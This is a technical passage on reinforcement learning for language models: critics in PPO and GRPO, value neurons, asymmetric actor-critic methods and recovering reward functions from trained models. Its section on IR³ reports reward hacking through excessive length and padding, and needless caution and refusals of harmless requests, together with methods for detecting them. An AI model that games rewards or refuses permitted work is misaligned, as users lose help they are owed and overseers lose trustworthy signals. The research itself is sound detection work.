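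A critic also requires computation. On command-line tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512, using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 attempts, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less computing time. PPO generally had the advantage on longer tasks, although the tasks differed in more than length. Wei and colleagues' critics also received information hidden from the actor, such as reference solutions or grading tests, and a critic without it might have helped less.

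Li and colleagues' results likewise show no consistent winner between ordinary PPO and GRPO:

| Model and tests | PPO | GRPO | PPO with the critic trained at few points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, mathematics | 37.6% | 39.3% | 45.6% |
| 4 billion parameters, general reasoning | 52.0% | 56.4% | 59.3% |
| 8 billion parameters, mathematics | 48.5% | 47.9% | 50.5% |
| 8 billion parameters, general reasoning | 64.4% | 64.9% | 66.4% |

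An actor can thus learn to satisfy a checker about as well without a critic as with one, given enough attempts. The critic mainly affects how many attempts the actor needs. These scores measure only conformity to the checker, so two actors with equal scores could still differ in what an observer can recover from them. Three recent papers argue that critic-free training still includes evaluation, but they locate it in different places.

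### A process reward model inside GRPO's update

A process reward model scores the intermediate steps of an answer, whereas a checker usually marks only the result. In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that GRPO also scores steps whenever some answers in a group begin the same way.

Take the group with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, and suppose the correct answer shares its opening line with one of the wrong answers. The opening occurs twice in the group, once with an advantage of 1.73 and once with −0.58. The average is 0.58. A process reward model that gave this opening a score of 0.5, because one of the two answers that used it succeeded, would produce the same advantage:

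(0.5 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ 0.58

After the two answers diverge, the rest of the correct one keeps its advantage of 1.73 and the rest of the wrong one keeps its −0.58. GRPO's update is therefore the same as if a separate model had scored each shared step by the average reward of the answers that contain it. The proof assumes that every token in the group has equal weight and that training makes only one update per batch. VinePPO estimates a step's value similarly, but it deliberately generates extra continuations, while GRPO uses any overlap that happens to occur.

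Overlap between answers was very common. Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with groups of six answers, and 99.8% of 6,700 groups had shared beginnings that produced step scores. This count is generous because a group qualifies even if two answers share just one token more than the others. The proportion of each answer that overlaps with another is more informative, and it rose sharply during training.

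Like a critic's forecasts, the implicit step scores depend on what the current actor tends to do next. Sullivan and Koller showed a consequence of this with a small language model that had to make four left-or-right choices. One path earned 1, the other seven paths with the same first choice earned −1, and all the rest earned 0.7. An actor that makes the first choice leading to the best path and then chooses at random averages −0.75. The model sampled the best path early in GRPO training, but none of the five runs took it in the last 50 training steps.

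Sullivan and Koller treat this as a flaw in GRPO, because the update counts a shared step once for every answer that contains it. When they divided by that count, the actor took the best path 75% of the time. The change also beat standard GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons on mathematics tests. But a perfect critic would also have forecast a low reward after the first step, given how the actor behaved at that point. The checker ranked the best path first throughout, but the actor failed to learn to take it.

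The hidden process reward model is a property of the training update. It has no weights, and its step scores are averages of the rewards within one group of answers, which the software can discard after the update. It cannot exist before reinforcement learning, because the answers have no rewards to average. The deployed actor may have learned from the step scores, but it doesn't contain the procedure that produced them.

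### Value gradients in the backward pass

Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, look for evaluation in the backward pass, the calculation used to adjust the actor's weights. It works out how a small change in each of the network's internal numbers would affect the training objective. They argue that the result resembles a value gradient, the slope of the expected reward with respect to the internal state. If raising one activation by 0.01 would raise the chance of success from 0.40 to 0.42, the value gradient for that activation is 2.

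The argument is exact for an idealised model in which every step is smooth. A small change in the state then produces a small change in the action, the next state and eventually the reward. Working backward along one attempt gives

λ_t = ∂R_t / ∂s_t

where R_t is the reward still to come and s_t is the state. (This λ is unrelated to the λ that controls bootstrapping.) Averaged over the possible futures from a given state, λ_t equals the value gradient ∂V/∂s. Training can therefore follow the slope of the value function without a network that forecasts value.

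A real language model breaks the chain of derivatives whenever it picks a token, because a tiny change in its probabilities usually leaves the token the same and occasionally replaces it with a different one. The backward pass cannot carry gradients through that jump, but it can still carry them through attention, which lets later tokens draw on the internal states of earlier ones. Asadulaev and colleagues argue that the missing part of the gradient is small when the model is nearly certain of its next token. Their bound on the missing part grows with the square root of the entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about that token.

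From this they predict that the gain from reinforcement learning will be proportional to the usable value-gradient signal multiplied by the room for improvement, meaning how much the model could gain by producing its better answers more often. They tested this on 20 checkpoints from the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. Each prompt contained a label, A, B, C or D, and the reward was the probability the model assigned to the matching answer. Across checkpoints, the predicted gain had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the gain from GRPO.

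That is moderate support for the prediction, but on an easy case for the theory. Asadulaev and colleagues chose a reward that varies smoothly with the model's outputs so that they could calculate the true gradient, and they describe the setup as partly toy-like. Copying one label also says little about whether the signal survives thousands of tokens of reasoning, which is where a critic should be most useful. (They also call PPO critic-free, although PPO normally trains a critic.)

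However accurate it is, this signal belongs to the training update. A chatbot only runs its network forward when it answers a user, so it does not compute the slope. The researchers measured the signal before reinforcement learning, but they had to supply the correct label and the reward. A reward could be traced through the checkpoints' internal states, but this does not mean that the checkpoints had already stored a judgement of which label was better.

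### Value neurons in the trained model

The third claim does concern the deployed actor. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from a language model's internal state whether the model's answer would be correct. The probe's inputs are neurons, which here means single numbers in the internal state at one layer. Xu and colleagues then removed the least important inputs, and the probe predicted about as well with less than 1% of the model's neurons. They call the remaining ones value neurons.

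The forecasts are informative but far from perfect. Xu and colleagues measured how often the probe ranks a problem that the model will solve above one that it will fail, where 0.5 is chance. Before the model began answering, the probe averaged 0.67 across four models and two sets of problems. The models' stated confidence scored 0.52. Question length alone scored 0.62, so part of the forecast may reflect obvious signs of difficulty. In a separate test at the end of an answer, the probe mostly scored above 0.8.

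These results add to the evidence, from *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, that a forecast of the reward is recoverable from an actor's internal states. Xu and colleagues went further and intervened. In a 7-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning, they set the top 1% of value neurons in one early layer to zero:

| Test | Intact model | Value neurons in layer 2 set to zero |
|---|---|---|
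| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC (reasoning) | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions (factual recall) | 27.2% | 24.2% |

The same intervention in layer 5 reduced MATH500 accuracy to 1.2%. Setting a random 1% of neurons to zero in layers 2 to 5 left accuracy at 74.6% on average, close to the original score.

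The model's reasoning clearly depends on these neurons, but that doesn't show that the model uses them to evaluate its chance of success. Their activations could carry other information about the problem that happens to predict success, and removing that information would also ruin the answers. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They note that probes trained on different answers might select different neurons, and that some of the selected neurons may matter because their activations are unusually large.

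A more direct test would raise or lower the forecast while leaving other information intact. If the actor evaluates in use, a falsely low forecast might lead it to abandon sound reasoning, and a falsely high one to persist with bad reasoning. Xu and colleagues name this kind of targeted steering as a next step.

They did show that outside software can make use of such signals. A second probe predicted how each new paragraph changed the chance of success, using what they call dopamine neurons, after the brain cells that respond to unexpected reward. At each step the model wrote four candidates and the software kept the one with the best prediction. Average accuracy on MATH500 across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the software chose at random. As with PPO-MCTS, this doesn't establish that the actor evaluates anything when it runs alone. (The models had no special training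 in grading their own work, which is the subject of a later section.)

Value neurons also appear to predate reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter base model with two models trained from it using different reinforcement learning pipelines. They measured overlap as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. For the top 1% of value neurons, the base model's overlap with its two descendants was 0.28 and 0.29, compared with 0.005 expected by chance, so roughly 45% of the selected neurons were the same. The two descendants overlapped slightly less with each other, at 0.24.

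The base model therefore probably learned to represent signs of likely success before any checker marked its answers in these training runs. The comparison covers only which neurons the probes selected, so reinforcement learning may still have strengthened those signals or changed how the model uses them. But finding value neurons in a trained actor is not by itself evidence that a critic or a checker produced them.

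## Critics that see what the actor cannot

Wei and colleagues' critics could read reference solutions and grading tests that the actor never received. Researchers call such designs asymmetric actor-critic methods. During training, a simulator or a test file can give the critic information that the released system will lack. In most of the earlier cases, the actor and critic received the same images or text, so the actor could in principle have learned whatever the critic had. But if the critic's judgement depends on a fact that the actor can neither observe nor infer, training cannot teach the actor to reproduce that judgement.

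### A hidden state

Suppose a hidden state is Left with probability 0.7 and Right with probability 0.3. The actor cannot observe it. It chooses Left or Right and earns 1 for matching the state and 0 otherwise. If it chooses Left with probability p, its average reward is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

The actor's best policy is to always choose Left, which scores 0.7. Under that policy, a critic that observes the state will correctly forecast 1 when the state is Left and 0 when it is Right, while a critic that doesn't observe the state would forecast 0.7 every time.

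Before training has finished, the accurate forecasts are p for Left and 1 − p for Right, which gives these advantages:

| Hidden state | Probability | Advantage of choosing Left | Advantage of choosing Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.7 | 1 − p | −p |
| Right | 0.3 | −(1 − p) | p |
| Average | | 0.4(1 − p) | −0.4p |

When the state is Right, the updates correctly push the actor towards Right. But the actor has only one probability for both states, so the updates from the two states combine, and the more common state determines their overall direction. The average update is 0.4p(1 − p), the same as with a critic that cannot observe the state.

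The standard was to match the state, and the trained actor meets it 70% of the time by always choosing Left. An observer could not infer this standard from what the actor does, because a reward for choosing Left would have produced the same behaviour. If the state later became Right 70% of the time, the actor would still choose Left and meet the standard only 30% of the time.

Copying an expert gives a worse result. An expert that observes the state chooses Left 70% of the time. An actor that imitates it without observing the state learns to choose Left with probability 0.7 and scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

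### Robots trained in simulation

Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, trained a robot arm in a simulator. The critic received the exact positions and velocities of the arm and a block, and the actor received camera images with depth. The training method adjusted the actor in whichever direction raised the critic's forecast for its action. The researchers then ran the actor on a real robot without any further training:

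| Task | Critic with exact state | Critic with images | Copying an expert with exact state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a block | 5/5 | 0/5 | 3/5 |
| Push it forward | 5/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Move it to a target | 5/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |

Five attempts per task is a small sample, but 15 successes against none is a clear difference. Even with the better-informed critic, the actor failed every attempt if the researchers did not vary the simulator's textures, lighting and camera position, or if they left out a technique that reuses failed attempts as examples of reaching other goals.

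These tasks hid very little from the actor. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) points out that each image showed practically the whole workspace. The actor could learn to find the block in the image, while the critic received the block's position directly. The results are therefore good evidence that exact information makes a critic easier to train, but little evidence about actors that lack important facts.

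### AlphaStar's critic

In the video game StarCraft II, players can see enemy units only when those units are within sight of their own. AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's program for the game, reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues gave its critic the opponent's observations as well as AlphaStar's own, but only during training (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). In a simplified test against fixed opponents, agents trained this way won 82% of games on average, compared with 22% when the critic lacked the opponent's observations.

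AlphaZero can keep its value network during play because both players see the whole board. AlphaStar's critic was trained with access to the opponent's observations, so it could not work the same way in a real match, where those observations are unavailable. AlphaStar needs only 55 million of its 139 million weights to play, and the critic's weights are not among them.

Suppose an opponent is secretly building flying units. The critic's forecast can take them into account at once, but the actor has to choose its defences based on what its own units have seen. Over many games that look the same to the actor, some with flying units and some without, training favours the defence that does best on average. The actor has a memory, so this average can change as soon as it sees something new.

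### Teams trained with a central critic

Teams of agents often use a similar arrangement called centralized training with decentralized execution. Each agent's actor receives only that agent's observations, while a critic used in training also receives information about the other agents.

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced MADDPG, a method of this kind. In one of the paper's tasks, a listener has to move to one of three coloured landmarks but does not know which. A speaker knows the target's colour and can send messages, but cannot move. With conventional methods, the listener learned to ignore the speaker and go to the middle of the landmarks. The reward depended on distance to the target, so the middle was a reasonable compromise for an agent that did not know the colour.

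With MADDPG, each agent's critic received both agents' observations and actions. The listener reached the target 84.0% of the time, compared with 32.0% for the same underlying method with separate critics. Lowe and colleagues suggest that the conventional methods lacked a consistent training signal. If the speaker sends the right message but the listener goes the wrong way, the speaker's reward still falls. A critic that receives both actions can distinguish this from a bad message. The trained listener still cannot observe the target colour, but it has learned to get it from the speaker. According to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), MADDPG is no longer widely used, but many later methods have adopted its centralized critic.

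*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) presents COMA, which uses a central critic to work out how much each agent contributed to a shared reward. For each agent, COMA compares the critic's forecast for the team's actual actions with a baseline. The baseline is the average forecast across that agent's possible actions, weighted by how likely its actor is to choose each one, with the other agents' actions held fixed. Suppose the forecast is 8 if a soldier shoots and 4 if it retreats, and its actor shoots 75% of the time. The baseline is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7, so shooting has an advantage of 1 and retreating has an advantage of −3.

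Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small StarCraft battles in which each unit saw only as far as it could shoot. These were the average win rates:

| Team | Best result with local critics | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56% | 83% | 87% |
| 5 marines | 63% | 71% | 81% |
| 5 wraiths | 57% | 76% | 82% |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27% | 39% | 47% |

Most of the gain came from giving the critic the full state, except in the battle with five marines, where COMA's baseline contributed slightly more. In the last battle, a simple hand-written rule won 63% of the time, more than any of these methods did on average.

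### Why the hidden state is not enough

A critic that receives only the hidden state can mislead an actor with a memory. Suppose the actor in the first example can look at the state before choosing, but looking reduces its reward by 0.1. Looking and then matching the state earns 0.9, more than the 0.7 for always choosing Left. Suppose also that the actor currently looks in one attempt out of ten and otherwise chooses Left.

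Looking does not change the hidden state, so a critic that receives only the state must give the same forecast before and after. The forecasts that best fit the rewards are about 0.99 for Left and 0.17 for Right, which average 0.75. If the update relies entirely on the next forecast, looking appears to be worth 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65. That is less than 0.7, so the actor learns to look even less often. A critic that also receives the actor's history correctly forecasts 1 after a look, whatever the state, so looking gets its true value of 0.9.

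Baisero and Amato give the general argument for why a critic that receives only the hidden state can misjudge value. The state determines how the environment will behave, but the actor chooses based on its history of observations and actions. Two histories can imply the same probabilities for the hidden states and still lead the actor to act differently. Their true values then differ, but the critic's average forecast is the same for both. The value of a state may also not be well defined, because it depends on which histories lead there, and these can be any length.

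They correct this by giving the critic both the history h and the state s. The average of its values over the possible states is then the ordinary value of the history:

V(h) = average of V(h, s) over the states s that are possible given h

The error in the example comes from bootstrapping. If the forecast for the hidden state were used only as a baseline, it would not change the average update, because the actor's choice does not depend on the hidden state given the actor's history.

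Baisero and Amato tested the correction on eight navigation tasks. In the two Heaven-Hell tasks, an agent has to visit a priest to find out which branch of a fork leads to heaven. Only agents whose critic received both history and state learned to solve them. At the fork, this critic predicted more reward if the agent had already visited the priest, while the state-only critic predicted the same reward either way. The state-only critic was competitive on just one of the eight tasks.

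The same objection applies to COMA, whose actors have memory but whose critic receives only current information. COMA's results show that the resulting bias need not be disastrous. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that state-based critics can bias the updates for teams too, and recommends starting with critics that use both history and state on an unfamiliar task.

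### Why extra information helps

A critic that observes the state can help even if it makes updates noisier. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* finds that critics with both history and state have the highest variance in theory, but often perform well because their values are easier to learn. Observing the state also adds noise in the first example. At p = 0.9, when each update uses the actual reward minus the forecast, the variance is 0.064 with an accurate critic that observes the state and 0.028 with an accurate critic that does not.

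Baisero and Amato likewise argue that the state is useful mainly because it gives the critic a good description of the situation from the start, which an ordinary critic has to learn to infer from a long history. They conjecture that a state drawn at random from those the history makes likely would work as well as the true one.

*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) identifies a more specific benefit. An actor with limited memory may store two different histories in the same way even though they imply different things about the hidden state. This is called aliasing. A critic restricted to the same memory can learn wrong values through bootstrapping, however much data it has. The paper's upper bound on an ordinary critic's error after a given amount of training includes an aliasing term that disappears when the critic also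 receives the state.

Their proof covers simple linear critics and a memory whose rules do not change during training. It also allows that the actor may be less able to fit advantages that depend on a state it cannot observe. A developer can still benefit without access to the full state. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) proves that any extra signal that depends on the hidden state leaves the average update correct, provided the critic also receives the history.

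### Learning to search

Real robots have also learned to look for information that only their critics received. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, trained robot arms to find and pick up objects. In the search tasks, the critic received the target's outline in the camera image, while the actor had only the robot's wrist camera and joint positions. The actor learned to imitate recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a higher advantage.

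On a simulated version of the task, this actor learned to scan the workspace and succeeded every time. An actor trained to copy an expert that knew the object's position levelled off at 80% success. The expert always went straight to the object without searching, so its imitator learned to go to the centre of the workspace and failed when the object was in a corner outside the camera's view.

On a real robot searching bookshelves, the actor moved back to view several shelves, scanned from the bottom up and approached the object once it came into view. Hu and colleagues scored searches by whether the robot found the object, approached it and kept it in view. Across four real search tasks, the actor scored between 73% and 92%, compared with between 33% and 80% for the same method with an ordinary critic. A hand-programmed search of every hiding place scored higher on two of the tasks, but took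 much longer.

A plausible explanation is that moves that help find the object earn a positive advantage, but the helpful moves differ between attempts. The actor cannot tell the attempts apart until it sees the object, so it learns a route that covers the likely places. An observer could infer from this route where the objects tended to be, and probably that finding them was rewarded.

Training with a better-informed critic also worked better in another simulated task, even though the object was always clearly visible to the actor. Hu and colleagues suggest that this was because the ordinary critic had to learn to find the object in the image.

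### Reference answers for language models

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) tests giving a language model's critic the correct answer to a mathematics problem while the actor receives only the problem. The problem already determines the answer, so seeing the answer does not change what the critic should forecast, but the critic no longer has to solve the problem. The critic's forecasts became more accurate, and the actor's training reward rose faster. The actor's score on a separate mathematics competition also rose faster but peaked earlier, which the paper attributes to overfitting on a small set of training problems.

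Unlike the actor in the hidden-state example, this actor can in principle work out what its critic received. Its training reward can rise whether it learns to solve such problems in general or only memorises how to answer the training problems.

Giving the critic the actor's own finished answer could bias the update, because the baseline for each token would then depend on that token. *Le Critique* (2026) notes that some methods instead give this kind of hindsight to a teacher model and train the actor to match the teacher's output probabilities. This avoids the baseline problem but changes the actor's objective to imitating a better-informed model. In the hidden-state example, an actor trained this way scored 0.58 instead of 0.7.

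## Recovering a reward function from a trained language model

Someone who has a released language model but not its reward source must work backwards from the model to find out what training rewarded. For one common kind of training, there is an exact formula for doing this, which requires the strength of a penalty applied during training and a copy of the model from before that training began.

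### The log-ratio formula

Training on human preferences usually rewards good answers and penalizes drift from a reference model, as in the PPO step described earlier. For a prompt x, training tries to maximize

average r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y, π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model and β is the strength of the penalty. KL(π, π_ref) is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over answers sampled from π.

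The best policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β × KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on π. KL is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

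The observer needs the second formula. Its last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when the observer compares two answers. This leaves the log-ratio, the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's trained probability to its reference probability.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers and β is 0.5:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 |
| Reference probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
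| Reference probability × exp(reward/β) | 0.800 | 1.478 |
| Trained probability | 0.351 | 0.649 |
| β × log-ratio | −0.412 | 0.588 |

The values in the last row differ by 1.0, the true difference in reward. The trained model alone gives 0.5 × log(0.649/0.351), or about 0.31. Training with a reward difference of only 0.31 could have produced an identical model if the reference had given both answers a probability of 0.5, so the true difference can't be recovered from the final weights alone.

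The trained probabilities can even rank the two answers in the wrong order. If the reference probabilities had been 0.95 for the worse answer and 0.05 for the better one, the same rewards would have produced trained probabilities of 0.72 and 0.28. The model would still usually give the worse answer, even though training had made the better one more than five times as likely as before.

The standard therefore lies in the change from the reference model, and developers can apply that change to another model. Proxy tuning multiplies a large model's token probabilities by the ratio of a small model's probabilities after training to its probabilities before training. If a third model gives A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, multiplying them by the ratios from the example and rescaling gives 0.17 and 0.83. Training the third model to the optimum with the original reward would have produced the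 same probabilities.

This also creates a practical problem, because the reference model may not be available. GLM-5.2's download list, for example, does not include a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning. If an observer uses an earlier checkpoint instead, the log-ratio also includes the effects of any training between that checkpoint and the reference model.

### Training a model as its own reward model

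*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) turned the formula into a training method, usually known as DPO. It starts from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard assumption that people prefer B to A with probability sigmoid(r(B) − r(A)). With the rewards in the example, they would prefer B about 73% of the time.

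Ordinary preference training first fits a reward model to choices between pairs of answers, then uses it to train the language model. DPO replaces the rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula with log-ratios and adjusts the language model until they predict the choices. It needs no separate reward model or critic, and the language model does not have to write new answers during training. An update has more weight when the log-ratios wrongly favour the rejected answer.

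Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model has an equivalent log-ratio form, which differs from it only by a constant for each prompt. They call the language model an implicit reward model because it both writes answers and defines a score for them.

Only differences between these scores are meaningful, so a negative score is not evidence that training disfavoured an answer. The log-ratio, averaged over the reference model's own answers, is negative whenever the trained model differs from the reference. In the example, the average is 0.8 × (−0.412) + 0.2 × 0.588, or about −0.21. This helps explain why DPO often makes even the preferred answers less probable, since developers commonly train the reference model on those answers first, which makes them typical of what it writes.

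### Scores for individual tokens

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, extend the result from whole answers to tokens. For the best policy under the penalty, the log-ratio of a token *a* in state *s* is

β log(π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

The right-hand side has the same form as the one-step advantage that PPO computes with a critic, without a discount. Unlike an ordinary critic's forecast, V* includes the penalty for drift and assumes that the best policy will write the rest of the answer. If training reached the optimum, anyone with the trained and reference models can therefore compute an advantage for every token without a critic.

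Suppose each answer in the example has two tokens. The first is A or B, the second is always a full stop, and the reward source gives the reward at the full stop. V* is 0.412 at the prompt and 1 after B. The log-ratio times β is 1 − 0.412 = 0.588 for the token B, and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 for the full stop. All the credit goes to B, where the model had a choice, although the reward came at the full stop.

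Rafailov and colleagues looked for this pattern in a 2.8-billion-parameter model that they had trained with DPO to summarize Reddit posts. One post described a $38,000 offer for an entry-level job. They changed a correct summary of the post to say that the offer was $250,000 and the job was a management position. The token scores identified both errors and changed little elsewhere, even though the preference data had compared only whole summaries. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from selected examples rather than a measured error rate.

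The formula also implies that, for a fully optimized actor, searching for the most probable answer is equivalent to searching with the reward, the penalty and a perfect value function. In a test on 256 prompts, keeping the five most probable partial summaries at each step raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10–15%. Keeping more than five lowered the win rate again and made the summaries much longer. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this as over-optimization of an imperfect learned reward. The equivalence is consistent with the gains PPO-MCTS made with a saved critic, because training had not brought those actors to the optimum.

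### Reconstructing a reward from samples

Observers often cannot obtain a model's exact probabilities, but they may be able to collect its answers. Inverse reinforcement learning is the general name for methods that infer a reward from behaviour.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained language models of 70 million and 410 million parameters to avoid toxic text, then fitted new rewards to the results. The recovered rewards classified text as toxic or non-toxic with 84% and 89% accuracy, slightly better than the original reward model, so they are not copies of it. The choice of examples made recovery easier, because contrasting non-toxic text from the trained model with toxic text from the original language model already indicated that the standard concerned toxicity.

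A single recovered reward can also look more certain than it is. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) instead infers a probability distribution over possible rewards. It treats the trained model as a noisy guide to the standard, so some of that model's answers may be worse than the original model's. Each batch of answer pairs normally narrows the distribution, and a batch that widens it is a warning that the evidence conflicts or the assumed form of the reward is wrong. Training the original model on the average recovered reward reduced toxicity about as much as training it on the true reward. The method considers only rewards that are a weighted sum of fixed features. A narrow distribution therefore shows that the data favour one reward within that family, but the true standard may lie outside it.

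The broadest test, in *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), covers five known reward models. For each prompt, *IR³* collects one answer from the trained model and four from the original model, then trains a separate network to pick out the trained model's answer. The ideal network scores each answer by its log-ratio plus a constant for the prompt, so the method uses only samples to estimate the same quantity as the DPO formula.

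The recovered scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true rewards, where 1 is a perfect match, and ordered 84–88% of answer pairs correctly. Beigi and colleagues also retrained the original model with each recovered reward. The resulting models won 46–49% of head-to-head comparisons, judged by GPT-4, against the models trained on the true rewards.

This is good evidence that the recovered rewards are useful for training, but weaker evidence that they match the original standard everywhere. A recovered reward could pass the retraining test and still be wrong about answers that none of the models tends to write.

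IR³ is designed to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through features that do not make its answers better. Beigi and colleagues split the recovered reward into contributions from thousands of learned features, then look for features whose contributions are unusually large on known examples of hacking. For a model that had learned to write overly long answers, the 22 suspect features included restatement, needless caveats and padding with lists.

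The table shows how often each score ranks a hacked answer above a normal one, where 0.5 is chance:

| Type of hacking | Suspect features | Original reward | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimizing an imperfect reward | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Excessive length | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Excessive caution | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

Further training with a penalty on the suspect features reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while appropriate refusals of harmful requests rose slightly. The diagnosis needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so the developer must already know what the problem looks like. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards could explain the same model. They aim for a reward that explains the change in behaviour, not necessarily the one used in training.

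### Why implicit rewards often misjudge paraphrases

The log-ratio can be inaccurate on new answers even when it fits the training data perfectly. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared it with an explicit reward model, which adds a small output layer that computes a score from the network's internal state. They trained both kinds from the same language models, on the same preferences and with the same loss.

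In one experiment, the preferred answers agreed with a statement and the rejected answers disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit models almost completely reversed the intended order.

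Razin and colleagues attribute this to the way raising the probability of one wording can lower that of others that would fit in the same place, including its paraphrases. Lowering the probability of a rejected wording can likewise raise the probability of its paraphrases. By contrast, an explicit reward model's score depends on the internal state, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings.

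The difference was smaller on larger and more varied datasets, and sometimes favoured the implicit models:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
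| Mathematics | The same subject in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit rewards are therefore more sensitive to wording, though not worse in general. An observer who computes log-ratios for a DPO model may recover a preference for certain phrases even though the labellers were judging meaning. The models in these experiments were trained directly on fixed pairs of answers, so it is unclear whether a model trained by PPO would have the same weakness.

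### Many rewards fit one policy

Even perfect knowledge of a policy does not identify its reward. As in the two-choice example, only differences in reward affect the policy, so the log-ratio cannot show whether the reward source scored all the answers to a prompt high or all of them low.

The ambiguity is greater at the level of tokens. Suppose a reward source adds 5 points for an opening line and subtracts 5 on the next token. The two changes cancel, so every complete answer with that opening keeps the same total, and the best policy stays the same. An observer cannot tell from the token scores whether the source rewarded a step for its own sake or only for the result it led to.

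*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives a more extreme case. If an agent receives a bonus for behaving randomly, the logarithm of its action probabilities is always a reward that explains its behaviour. For the trained model in the example, these rewards are −1.05 for A and −0.43 for B, which explain the model's choices perfectly but only restate its probabilities.

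Researchers can make the recovered reward unique by adding an assumption, such as a reward of zero for doing nothing. This selects one reward from the family without showing that it was the original. The choice often does not matter, because every reward in the family gives the same difference in value between any two policies in the same environment. It can matter if the environment changes, for example if a coding agent's tools start responding differently.

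Recovering a reward from a model does not prove that a reward source ever existed, because Rafailov and colleagues' token-level result implies that every language model is optimal for some reward. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) recovers token rewards from models that had only learned to copy example answers, and uses them for further training. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, likewise extract rewards from demonstrations. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, warn that the reward implied by a base model mainly measures how likely a text is, not whether its reasoning is sound.

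### Unfinished training and missing penalties

The log-ratio formula assumes that training reached the best policy, but real training stops earlier. If the developer in the example had stopped when the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, the formula would have given a reward difference of 0.49 instead of 1.0. With only two answers, this error changes the size of the difference but not how the answers rank, though the ranking can also change when there are many answers, because training may never have sampled some of the best ones.

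Errors from a critic can also end up in the recovered reward. If a bootstrapped critic had taught the two-choice actor to prefer B, an observer comparing that actor with its starting point would conclude that B had earned more reward. The log-ratio reflects the whole training process, of which the reward source is only one part.

The observer also needs to know β. Assuming β = 1 in the first example would double the recovered difference but still rank the answers correctly. Without a penalty, the size of the log-ratio has no fixed relation to the reward. The two-choice actor started at θ = 0 and stopped at θ = 2.94, so its log-ratios for A and B differ by 2.94, although the rewards differ by 1. More training would have increased that difference indefinitely.

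Some developers train without this penalty. Joselowitz and colleagues give a PPO objective that maximizes only the reward. The exact formula does not apply to a model trained this way, but their recovery method can still learn to separate toxic from non-toxic text because it looks for a reward that distinguishes the two sets of answers.

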